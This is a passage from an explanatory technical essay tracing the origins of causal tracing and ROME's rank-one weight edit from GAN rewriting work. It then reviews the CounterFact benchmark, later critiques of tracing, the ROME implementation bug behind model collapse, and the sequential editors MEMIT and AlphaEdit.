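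To measure the indirect effect of a neuron (one number in a hidden state), they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it has when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Researchers can rerun a language model on the same sentence under any combination of conditions, whereas in a drug trial they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

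They also applied this to attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. On one set of test sentences, changing 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. Among neurons, the strongest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, with only a small rise in the middle. This pattern is quite different from the factual traces, perhaps because every profession in that experiment was a single token. The association between "nurse" and "she" can already be in the word's embedding, whereas a model has to combine several tokens to represent "The Space Needle".

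The indirect effect in causal tracing is formally almost the same as the one Vig and colleagues measure, since both methods give one component its value from a different run. Vig and colleagues run the model on the ordinary sentence and insert a value from the altered one, while Meng and colleagues run it on the damaged sentence and insert a value from the ordinary one.

The starting point matters if the information reaches the answer by several routes. Damaging one route in a healthy run may change nothing because the others still work, while restoring one route in a damaged run can bring the answer back. Tracing therefore finds states that are sufficient to recover the answer but may not be necessary for it.

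### Did tracing come from the image work?

The experiments that switched a generator's units off and on came before both language studies. In his thesis, Bau compares removing tree units to a humorous story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, in which a patient who loses his "mother neurons" can no longer describe his mother but can still talk about the red dress she wore.

All three kinds of experiment set an internal value and watch the output, but they differ in most other respects:

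| Experiment | Starting run | What the researchers set | New value | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN units | Ordinary image | A set of units, often 20 | Zero, or the average where the object is present | Pixels of the object |
| Vig and colleagues | Ordinary sentence | Neurons or attention heads | Value from an altered sentence | Ratio of two continuations |
| Causal tracing | Sentence with a damaged subject | One hidden state, or ten MLP or attention outputs | Value from the undamaged sentence | Probability of the right token |

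In the GAN experiments, the researchers looked for units that matched a concept they had already chosen, usually within one layer. Causal tracing instead tests the state at every token and layer, and it doesn't need a label for what each state represents.

The written record suggests that causal tracing came directly from mediation analysis. Meng and colleagues describe it as an extension of Vig's work and related studies of language models. They cite the GAN rewriting paper for the weight update but don't cite *GAN Dissection*. The thesis predates the GPT paper, so it isn't evidence either way. In *Knowing What Neural Networks Know*, on his website, Bau lists causal tracing among three new concepts in the GPT work and doesn't say it came from the image experiments. But he writes that factual knowledge in GPT "also corresponds to a localized computation", which suggests he sees a similarity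 between the two lines of work.

Shared researchers connect these projects more than citations do. Bau worked on both the GAN experiments and the GPT paper, and Yonatan Belinkov worked on both the gender-bias study and the GPT paper. In 2020 they and Sebastian Gehrmann, another of Vig's co-authors, helped organise an MIT course on the internal structure of deep networks. The image work therefore quite likely had some influence on the GPT paper, even if nobody wrote it down.

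Bau and Belinkov later contributed to a history of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). It counts the GAN unit experiments, alongside early work on language, among the "first hints" of the current wave of causal research on neural networks. It credits Vig and colleagues with making the approach widely popular.

Mueller and colleagues define an indirect effect broadly enough that the replacement value can be zero, an average or a value from another input. By that definition, switching off tree units also measures an indirect effect. But they applied this framework in hindsight, so the fact that it covers both kinds of experiment doesn't show that one led to the other.

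## ROME: the same update applied to a fact in GPT

ROME's weight update has a clear written source, while the origin of causal tracing takes some inference. Meng and colleagues insert a new key-value pair into a GPT layer, and they credit Bau and colleagues with showing how to do this optimally. They repeat the derivation in their appendix, describing it as the classical least-squares solution together with the rank-one rule from the GAN paper.

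### The evidence of descent

In the closing discussion of the GAN paper, Bau and colleagues predicted that it would become increasingly attractive to rewrite the rules in models such as the large language model GPT-3 and the audio generator WaveNet. They mentioned the styles, sentiments and topics that large models represent, but not facts, so this was a general direction more than a plan for ROME.

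The papers also share people and funding. Bau worked on the GAN, classifier and GPT papers. He and Kevin Meng contributed equally to the GPT paper, which credits Torralba for discussions and financial support. All three papers acknowledge the same grant from DARPA, the research agency of the US military, and the GAN and GPT papers share a second one. The citation and the repeated derivation leave no real doubt about where the update came from, though the shared grants are only weak evidence of this.

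The classifier edit is better described as a separate extension of the 2020 method than as a step toward ROME. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* came out between the 2020 paper and the GPT paper, but the renamed GPT paper doesn't cite it. The classifier paper mentions fact editing in language models only as concurrent work by other groups, and it has none of the main changes that Meng and colleagues made to the 2020 method. Bau could still have carried lessons from one project to the other without citing them.

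By 2021, three groups had already proposed ways to change facts in language models, and none of them used the GAN update. ROME therefore took its way of changing weights from image generators, but language researchers were already working on the problem it addressed.

### From "Space Needle" to "Paris"

Suppose the goal is to make GPT-2 XL complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". Meng and colleagues change one matrix, W_proj, the second of the two matrices in the MLP of layer 18. In this model it turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600. The 6,400 numbers are the key and the 1,600 are the value. (These have nothing to do with the keys and values inside attention.)

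The researchers first need a key that stands for the Space Needle. They run text ending in "The Space Needle" through the model and record the 6,400 numbers at the last token of the name. These numbers depend somewhat on the words before the name, so they have GPT generate short random beginnings, put each one before the name, and average the results. The main text gives 50 beginnings of 2 to 10 tokens, while the appendix gives 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Adding the beginnings raised the combined score on their main benchmark slightly, from 86.1 to 89.2, but using more or longer ones made almost no difference.

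Since the words after the name can't affect the key, every fact about the tower has the same key. The new value therefore has to supply "Paris" while preserving everything else the model retrieves with that key.

To find such a value, the researchers leave all the weights alone and search for a list of 1,600 numbers. They put the list in place of the MLP's output at the last token of "Space Needle", let the later layers run, and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce

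loss = −log P(Paris | "The Space Needle is in downtown") + drift penalty

ROME averages the first term, which shrinks as "Paris" becomes more likely, over the random beginnings. The drift penalty uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another, to compare the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" with those of the unedited model. This penalty is meant to keep the model treating the Space Needle as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps.

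The last step writes the pair into W_proj. The closed form from the linear case applies directly because the researchers define the value at the matrix's output. For C, they collected 100,000 keys from Wikipedia articles, using every token and not only names. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

After the edit, the matrix returns exactly the new value for the averaged key. In a real sentence, the key at "Needle" differs slightly from the average, so the output is only close to the new value. As with the cells of a church picture, the edit also affects every other token whose key partly matches the update direction. C keeps this effect small for ordinary prose, but the names of towers and landmarks make up a tiny share of Wikipedia's tokens, so C gives little specific protection to the subjects most like the Space Needle.

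### What changed between images and text

The same formula appears in all three projects, but the researchers filled in its parts differently:

| | GAN (2020) | Classifier (2021) | GPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix edited | A convolutional layer, rearranged as a matrix | A convolutional layer; in ResNet, the last one in a block | The second MLP matrix of one layer |
| Source of the key | Features where the user pastes the object; marked context regions set the direction | Features of the altered photograph | Average at the last token of the subject, over random beginnings |
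| Source of the value | Features copied from another generated image | Features of the original photograph | Search for an output that makes the new answer likely |
| Source of C | Features from the generator's ordinary images | Features from the whole test set | 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text |
| Solving for the update | Gradient descent along the allowed directions | Gradient descent along the allowed directions | Closed form, once the value is known |
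| Choice of layer | Test of how well patches draw on their own | Score on validation images | Causal tracing |
| Measure of specificity | Visible change outside the edited region (LPIPS) | Loss of accuracy on ordinary test images | Whether similar subjects keep their true answer |

In the classifier work, Santurkar and colleagues computed C from the same test images on which they then measured lost accuracy. They didn't use the labels, but the update protected those images, so the measured side effects may be a little smaller than they would be on new photographs. Meng and colleagues computed C from general text instead, which is closer to how someone would use the method.

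The move from gradient descent to a closed form is mostly a rearrangement. For the GAN, the value is known and gradient descent searches for the multiples Λ, whereas for GPT, gradient descent searches for the value and Λ is then calculated from it. In both cases the direction is fixed and the search is over a single column of numbers, at least for a rank-one edit. The methods still differ in that Meng and colleagues replace the MLP's output at one position in the sentence while searching for the value, so the search doesn't account for how the new weights will affect other tokens. Only C accounts for those effects.

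The most important change is where the value comes from. Bau and colleagues put trees on towers by copying the value from a place where the generator was already drawing a tree. The classifier edit likewise used the features of a real road. Both values already existed in the network, and the researchers could see what they represented.

Text has no obvious place to copy "is in Paris" from. One candidate is the MLP's output at the end of "The Eiffel Tower", but if the hypothesis about factual recall is right, this would also include what the tower is made of, who engineered it and when it was built. ROME avoids this problem by searching for a value that makes the model produce the right answer, but nobody knows what else that value contains. Twenty steps of optimisation may find the model's own way of representing "is in Paris", or an unusual pattern that leads the later layers to favour the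 word "Paris" by some other route.

This makes ROME closer to fine-tuning than the image edits are. ROME trains directly on the desired answer, whereas the classifier edit never used a label. Unlike fine-tuning, though, ROME trains only one value, which the update then ties to one key.

A successful edit is also weaker evidence about the original network than it was for the generator. When a copied tree appears on a tower, the layer must already use that pattern to draw trees. In GPT, the new value is optimised to produce "Paris", so a successful edit shows that the layer can be made to supply the answer, but not whether it supplied "Seattle" before the edit.

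### The second source: MLP layers as memories

Meng and colleagues drew on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) for an account of where a language model might store its facts, a question that did not arise in the GAN paper. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, but most research at the time had focused on attention.

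In the version of the memory that Geva and colleagues describe, each neuron in the middle of the MLP holds one pair. Its incoming weights, from the first matrix, are the key, and its outgoing weights, from the second, are the value. If the neuron's key matches the current text, the neuron becomes active and adds its value to the output:

MLP output = m1 v1 + m2 v2 + m3 v3 + ...

Here m1 is how strongly the first neuron is active, v1 is its value, and so on.

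They tested this on a 16-layer model trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. It had 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in total. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", while one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Neurons in layers 1 to 9 mostly matched wording, and those in the higher layers mostly matched topics. Each neuron was judged by only one person, and only from its strongest examples, so it is hard to tell from these labels what a neuron does when it is weakly active.

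The evidence for the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word matched the word that followed the neuron's most strongly activating training example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, they matched for 3.5% of neurons, which is far more than the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority.

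They also found that a layer's output usually depends on many neurons together. A typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In every layer, the layer's overall top word differed from the top word of every single neuron in at least about 68% of cases. Many of the exceptions involved very common words such as "the", or very short inputs.

This last result is a problem for editing a fact by changing one neuron. In ROME, Meng and colleagues interpret the same calculation differently, treating the full list of activities (m1, m2, m3, ...) as a single key and the entire output as its value. In Geva and colleagues' account, the first matrix holds the keys. Here it only computes the key, and the second matrix alone is the memory. As in Kohonen and Anderson's memory, no entry in this matrix belongs to a single key-value pair.

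A small example shows why this matters for editing. Suppose an MLP has three neurons and three subjects activate them as follows:

- Space Needle: (1, 1, 0)
- Eiffel Tower: (1, 0, 1)
- Big Ben: (0, 1, 1)

Each neuron is active for two of the three subjects. Changing the first neuron's value changes the output for both the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, changing the second's affects the Space Needle and Big Ben, and changing the third's has no effect on the Space Needle. Adding the same vector to the first two values and subtracting it from the third changes the output for the Space Needle by twice that vector and leaves the other two outputs unchanged. The proportions (1, 1, −1) are those of C^-1 k* when C is computed from these three keys.

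The watermark edit in the church generator probably worked better than switching off units for the same reason. ROME's move away from per-neuron memories therefore repeats, in a language model, the GAN work's move from switching units to rewriting weights. Dai and colleagues, one of the three groups with an earlier fact editor, had taken the per-neuron approach, looking for "knowledge neurons" connected with a fact and editing only those neurons' weights.

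(Meng and colleagues describe the model that Geva and colleagues studied as a masked language model, the type that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. It actually predicts the next word, as GPT does, so the earlier findings apply to GPT more directly than the ROME paper suggests.)

The per-neuron view remained in use after ROME. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the MLP as the same sum over neurons and builds on the interpretation of the MLP as a store of knowledge.

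### A benchmark of false facts

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, an existing set of questions and answers. The edited model gave the requested answer in 99.8% of cases and lost no accuracy on unrelated facts. But every other editor they tried also scored within about a point of the unedited model on unrelated facts. The benchmark picks these facts at random, so after an edit to a fact about a Seattle landmark, the test might be a question about a labour dispute in Australia, even though any damage is more likely to affect facts about other things in Seattle.

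They therefore built a harder benchmark, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Each record specifies a false fact to which the model initially assigns a low probability. One changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. That record also contains two rewordings of the statement and ten prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is true, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the answer should remain Ankara. Because the facts are false, the model can't have learned them in training, so if it gives the new answer, the edit is responsible.

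The three main scores compare two probabilities:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the old one.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for the reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects in which the old, correct answer is still more likely than the new one.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. An editor with 100% on the first two and 10% on the third would get 25, while an ordinary average would be 70.

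The comparison on GPT-2 XL used 7,500 records. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far any single weight may move. MEND and KE each train a second network in advance to turn a requested edit into a weight change.

| Editor | Combined score | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
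| Knowledge neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| KE | 52.2 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 14.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Most editors can make the model repeat the new fact, so their efficacy scores hardly differ. Ordinary fine-tuning carries over to rewordings but also makes the model place most of the neighbours in Glasgow instead of Ankara. Constrained fine-tuning mostly leaves the neighbours alone but fails on half of the rewordings. ROME does well on both rewordings and neighbours. Its neighbourhood score is 2.7 points below the unedited model's 78.1%, which is itself below 100% because the model doesn't know all the true answers.

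The knowledge-neuron method barely changes anything, which fits the argument against editing single neurons. But Dai and colleagues designed it for BERT, a masked language model, and Meng and colleagues ran it on GPT with default settings, so the method may be more effective than this result suggests.

The fine-tuning baselines are fairer, since the researchers searched for the best layer for each. Neither has anything like ROME's random beginnings or drift penalty, though both could use them. The table shows that ROME as a whole beats simple fine-tuning, but not how much of the advantage comes from the rank-one update. Removing the key statistics C, or fine-tuning with the loss ROME uses to find its value, would have helped separate the contributions.

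Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL worked best in layer 1, and constrained fine-tuning in layer 0, far below the layers that causal tracing had identified. But ROME worked best in the middle layers. When Meng and colleagues tried it at different layers and tokens, edits at the last token of the subject carried over best to new wordings in layer 18. They take this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. On average, this experiment does agree with causal tracing, but the best place to edit evidently depends on the editing method as well as the model.

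ROME's results hold across model sizes. On 2,000 records with GPT-J, it scored 91.5 overall, compared with 68.7 for constrained fine-tuning and 63.2 for MEND. GPT-J's neighbourhood score was 78.9 after ROME's edits, down from 83.0 before editing. On two smaller versions of GPT-2, ROME scored 87.4 and 88.2 overall.

These scores are somewhat lenient, because an edit counts as a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if "Glasgow" is at 2% and "Ankara" at 1%. ROME's edits are usually much stronger than that. Meng and colleagues also report the gap between the two probabilities, and on average the new answer led by 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and by 62.7 on the rewordings.

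More seriously, none of the three scores tests other facts about the same subject. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris could also change its architect or its age, and the neighbourhood prompts wouldn't detect this because they are all about other subjects. Facts about the Space Needle are the most exposed to the edit because they all share one key. The drift penalty covers only the continuation of "The Space Needle is a".

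### What the edited models write

Some of this damage shows up in longer texts. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one text from GPT-2 XL described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. It doesn't happen every time. In another sample from the same edited model, the game had a new studio led by a former Microsoft employee. They found the drift less often in GPT-J and suggest that a larger model may have more room to keep facts separate.

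The best samples do more than repeat the inserted sentence. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote that it was across from St. Peter's Basilica. After another moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby. The edits contained neither detail, so the model must have combined the new locations with information it already had about Rome and Scotland.

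To test whether the MLP was the right place for the edit, the researchers also tried changing the Eiffel Tower's location by editing attention weights in a late layer. The model then answered "Rome" to the original prompt, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described a symbol of France. This matches their view that late attention only reads out a fact the MLPs have already retrieved. However, they edited the attention weights by constrained fine-tuning and the MLP with ROME. Constrained fine-tuning also generalised poorly when they applied it to an MLP, so the editing method may explain part of the difference in results.

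Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 inserted facts, generated by the original model, the model edited with ROME and the model edited with constrained fine-tuning. They ranked the texts 150 times for consistency with the new fact and 150 times for fluency. They were 1.8 times more likely to rank ROME's text above the fine-tuned model's for consistency, but 1.3 times less likely to do so for fluency. The automatic fluency score, which mainly detects repetition, had barely differed between the two. The exact ratios are uncertain because each fact received only three rankings for each criterion, but the loss of fluency suggests that the edits have side effects that the benchmark's scores don't measure.

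An edited model can also generate further falsehoods that are consistent with the new fact. After an edit changed the ice hockey player Marián Hossa's sport to baseball, the model generated text in which he complained about his fastball and was described as the first African-American in the big leagues. All three volunteers who ranked this text put it first for both consistency and fluency. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible new facts with no basis in evidence.

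An edit also works in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the" with "Space Needle". The edit acts when the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", but here the model has to predict the name before reading it. The relevant key is the one for "Seattle", which the edit barely affects. Changing both statements takes two edits, and even then the model might still produce many other sentences that imply the old location. ROME therefore changes what the model retrieves when it reads a name, which is narrower than changing what a person would call a fact.

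Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. ROME inserts only one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, handles larger numbers of edits.

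## Does the method hold up: tracing without editing, and many edits in a row

Like the image work, ROME assumes that finding where a network computes something shows where to edit it, that protecting the average statistics of ordinary keys protects the rest of the network, and that a layer is a memory of key-value pairs. Researchers have since tested all three assumptions on language models, and each holds only in part.

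### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that the middle layers stood out in both tracing and editing, but only on average. These averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact gives no information about where to edit it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They used GPT-J and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded how much of the lost probability came back, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They then used ROME to edit the same fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer:

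rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before) / (1 − P before)

If an edit raises the new answer from 2% to 51%, it achieves half of the possible increase and scores 0.5.

For many facts, tracing effects peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J. Yet ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%. Edits at layer 6 did not work better for facts with stronger tracing effects there, which suggests that tracing doesn't show where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero in most other layers.

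Hase and colleagues also ran regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves tracing very little to explain. The paraphrase score is a better test because the choice of layer explains only 27.9% of its variation. Adding the tracing effect raises this to 30.3%, so tracing explains little even when layer choice leaves most of the variation unexplained.

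The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, and when the researchers set internal states to zero instead of restoring them. They also checked 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, because the choice of layer might not matter for facts whose effects were more spread out. For those 74 facts, tracing added 0.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

One possible objection is that tracing restores a true answer, whereas ROME inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks:

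- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gives when noise damages the subject.
- Fact erasure makes the true answer less likely.
- Fact amplification makes the true answer more likely.
- Fact forcing makes the model give the true answer even though noise has damaged the subject.

They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores the layer explains alone, then how much the layer and the tracing effect explain together.

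| Task | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false fact | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Fact erasure | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Fact amplification | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from fact forcing, which has little practical use but is most similar to tracing. Knowing where a fact shows up in the trace didn't help much even with erasing it.

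Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others, so a fact may be able to sit in many layers even if only some of them actually hold it. They didn't test this explanation. They still think tracing is useful for showing where the model's internal states carry a fact while it processes a sentence, which is a different question from which weights to change. They credit tracing with helping to reveal the role of the subject's last token.

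They thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods with them. Bau later co-wrote *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), which cites their work as showing that the locations found by tracing are not necessarily the best ones to edit. So at least one of ROME's authors seems to accept the result.

Some researchers now use ROME without tracing. Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, edited moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, such as changing what cheating demonstrates from "dishonesty" to "resourcefulness". They ran the experiments in 2024, using an editing library's default layer. ROME produced the requested judgement essentially every time. The new judgement carried over with a score of 0.79 out of 1 when they reworded the verb, but only 0.27 when they reworded the action.

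The drop occurs because ROME takes the key from the last token of the action, so "committing academic dishonesty" has a different key from "cheating". LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, scored 0.93 and 0.86 on the same two tests. Ripa and Davies's experiment shows that tracing isn't needed for each new edit, but not that any layer would work, because they didn't compare layers and the library's default presumably comes from Meng and colleagues' settings.

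(In a small experiment with relations between entities, Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, got nearly the same scores from layer 5 as from layer 17. However, neither edit did much better on reworded questions than the unedited model.)

### Why single edits could break the model

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that some single ROME edits from CounterFact ruined GPT-J, even though ROME's key statistics C are meant to keep an edit from disturbing other text. After these edits, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose sharply, and it generated meaningless strings of words.

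Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for a cause in the method's objective and found none. The cause was in the code. ROME averages the subject's key over several random beginnings. Write k* for this average and k' for the key that the prompt gives with nothing before it. The update direction is d = C^-1 k* in both the published formula and the code, but they scale it differently:

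formula: Λ = (v* − W0 k*) / (d^T k*)

code: Λ = (v* − W0 k') / (d^T k')

The denominator in the formula is always positive because it is computed by comparing the averaged key with itself, but the code compares two different keys, so its denominator can come close to zero. When it does, the division produces an enormous change to the weights.

Suppose C is the identity matrix, k* = (1, 0), k' = (0.01, 1), and the output has to rise by 1. The direction is then (1, 0). The formula gives Λ = 1 / 1 = 1, while the code gives Λ = 1 / 0.01 = 100. The code's edit appears to work because it raises the output for k' by exactly 1, but it also shifts the output for an ordinary key of (1, 0) by 100. C can't prevent this because it only determines the direction, and the error is in the length.

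Gupta and colleagues tried two repairs. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, as the formula requires, and p-ROME uses the prompt-only key throughout. They applied 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first separately, each to a fresh copy of the model, and then in a row to the same copy:

| Edits and version | Combined score | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, original code | 89.3 | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
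| Separate, r-ROME | 92.2 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| In a row, original code | 57.5 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| In a row, r-ROME | 80.2 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| In a row, p-ROME | 75.6 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

The original code eventually reached one of the damaging edits, after which the model failed at everything, including earlier edits. With r-ROME, the model no longer collapsed suddenly, and the updates grew smoothly in size.

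But r-ROME's neighbourhood score of 59.5 is poor. A model with no preference between the old and new answers would score about 50, and unedited GPT-J scored 83.0 in Meng and colleagues' tests. On average, the true answer led by only 0.16 percentage points after the 5,000 edits. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance still declines as edits accumulate.

Some edits still fail with the correct formula. In the example above, it raises the output for k' by only 0.01, so someone who types the prompt without a random beginning will hardly notice the edit. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) describes this problem for the facts that had caused collapses. Using averaged keys consistently kept the model stable, but the edits mostly failed on the plain prompts. Adding one of the random beginnings to the prompt raised efficacy to 100% on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the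 edits still worked on only 17% and 33% of rewordings, and a user would have to know which prompts need the extra text.

### Many facts at once

Even in a bug-free implementation, each new ROME edit can also disturb the facts that earlier edits inserted. ROME computes C once, from ordinary text, so C gives those facts little protection.

MEMIT, by Meng and colleagues, inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. It also relaxes ROME's constraint. ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly and then minimises the disturbance to ordinary keys. MEMIT adds the two errors together and minimises the sum:

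|W K1 − V1|² + |(W − W0) K0|²

K1 and V1 hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K0 holds the ordinary keys. In *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the solution for one layer appears as

change = R K1^T (C + K1 K1^T)^-1

where R = V1 − W0 K1 is the gap between the desired and current outputs. When the edits come in several rounds, the key statistics of all earlier edits go inside the brackets too, which gives those facts some protection.

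For a single new fact, MEMIT's change simplifies to R d^T / (1 + d^T k*), with d = C^-1 k* as before. ROME's change has the same form but without the 1 in the denominator, so MEMIT moves the weights in the same direction by a smaller amount.

In the small memory with three ordinary keys, the aim was to raise the output for (1, 0) from 1 to 5. ROME's update achieved this exactly but moved the other two outputs by 2 each. The relaxed version reached only 2.6 and moved the others by 0.8 each. A compromise this strong would be useless for inserting facts, and Fang and colleagues note that existing editors give the new facts more weight. This makes edits succeed more often but protects everything else less.

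Their method, AlphaEdit, tries to avoid the compromise by changing the weights only in directions that ordinary keys don't use. If multiplying a change by every ordinary key gives zero, the layer's output for those keys stays the same, however large the change is. Such changes lie in the null space of the keys.

The method has three steps:

1. Collect 100,000 keys from Wikipedia, compute C, and split it into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a number that measures how strongly the keys use it.
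2. Keep only the directions whose number is below 0.01, and build a matrix P that removes everything else from a proposed change.
3. Find the change that best stores the new facts after this removal, with penalties for large changes and for disturbing the facts from earlier edits.

P depends only on the ordinary keys, so one can compute it once and reuse it for every edit.

ROME weights its update toward directions where the mean square is small, while AlphaEdit completely removes the parts of the update where it is large. In the earlier example, one feature had a mean square of 4 and another had 0.04, and the update direction was (0.5, 50). With a cutoff between 0.04 and 4, AlphaEdit would replace the 0.5 with zero.

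However, AlphaEdit's guarantee that ordinary outputs stay unchanged depends on this cutoff. If C has an inverse, as ROME's formula requires, its exact null space contains only the zero vector, so AlphaEdit can't make any change. Treating small eigenvalues as zero makes edits possible, but the guarantee then holds only approximately. It also covers only the sampled keys.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in a row. Each cell below gives efficacy, then the paraphrase score, then the neighbourhood score.

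| Editor | Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 |
| ROME | 64.4 / 61.4 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 54.2 / 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 |

AlphaEdit improves on MEMIT in every column, and by a very large margin on Llama 3. The comparison with ROME is less informative because ROME's scores look like those of the original code after a collapse. r-ROME did much better on GPT-J after more than twice as many edits.

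AlphaEdit also lowers the neighbourhood score on Llama 3 by about 22 points, even though it is supposed to leave preserved knowledge unchanged. This is probably because AlphaEdit, like ROME, relies on a general sample of text, which contains few of the subjects most similar to the edited ones.

### Ten thousand edits and newer models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the 2,000 edits and got nearly the same efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. (They describe ROME and MEMIT as having no explicit protection for other knowledge, but their formulas leave out the key statistics.) They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy.

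| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

A score near 50 means that the model in effect no longer favors the answer it is supposed to give. The researchers suggest that the available directions may fill up at around 5,000 edits. This is plausible, since each edit uses some of a limited space, but it is hard to square with GPT-J's recovery, because further edits shouldn't free up space. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation.

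Llama 3 also did worse on other tests. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a text, it fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also began to get worse at telling harmful requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that sound alarming.

AlphaEdit works better on some newer designs than on others. On Qwen2.5, with 3 billion weights, efficacy after 2,000 edits was 99.8%, and the neighbourhood score fell only from 84.0 to 80.0. On Gemma 2, efficacy was 45.3%. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the assumption that the effect of a weight change reaches the hidden state unaltered. Efficacy on Phi-3 was 48.9%, but the unedited model already scored 46.4% and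 barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in their setup, so we can't conclude much about the editor from that test.

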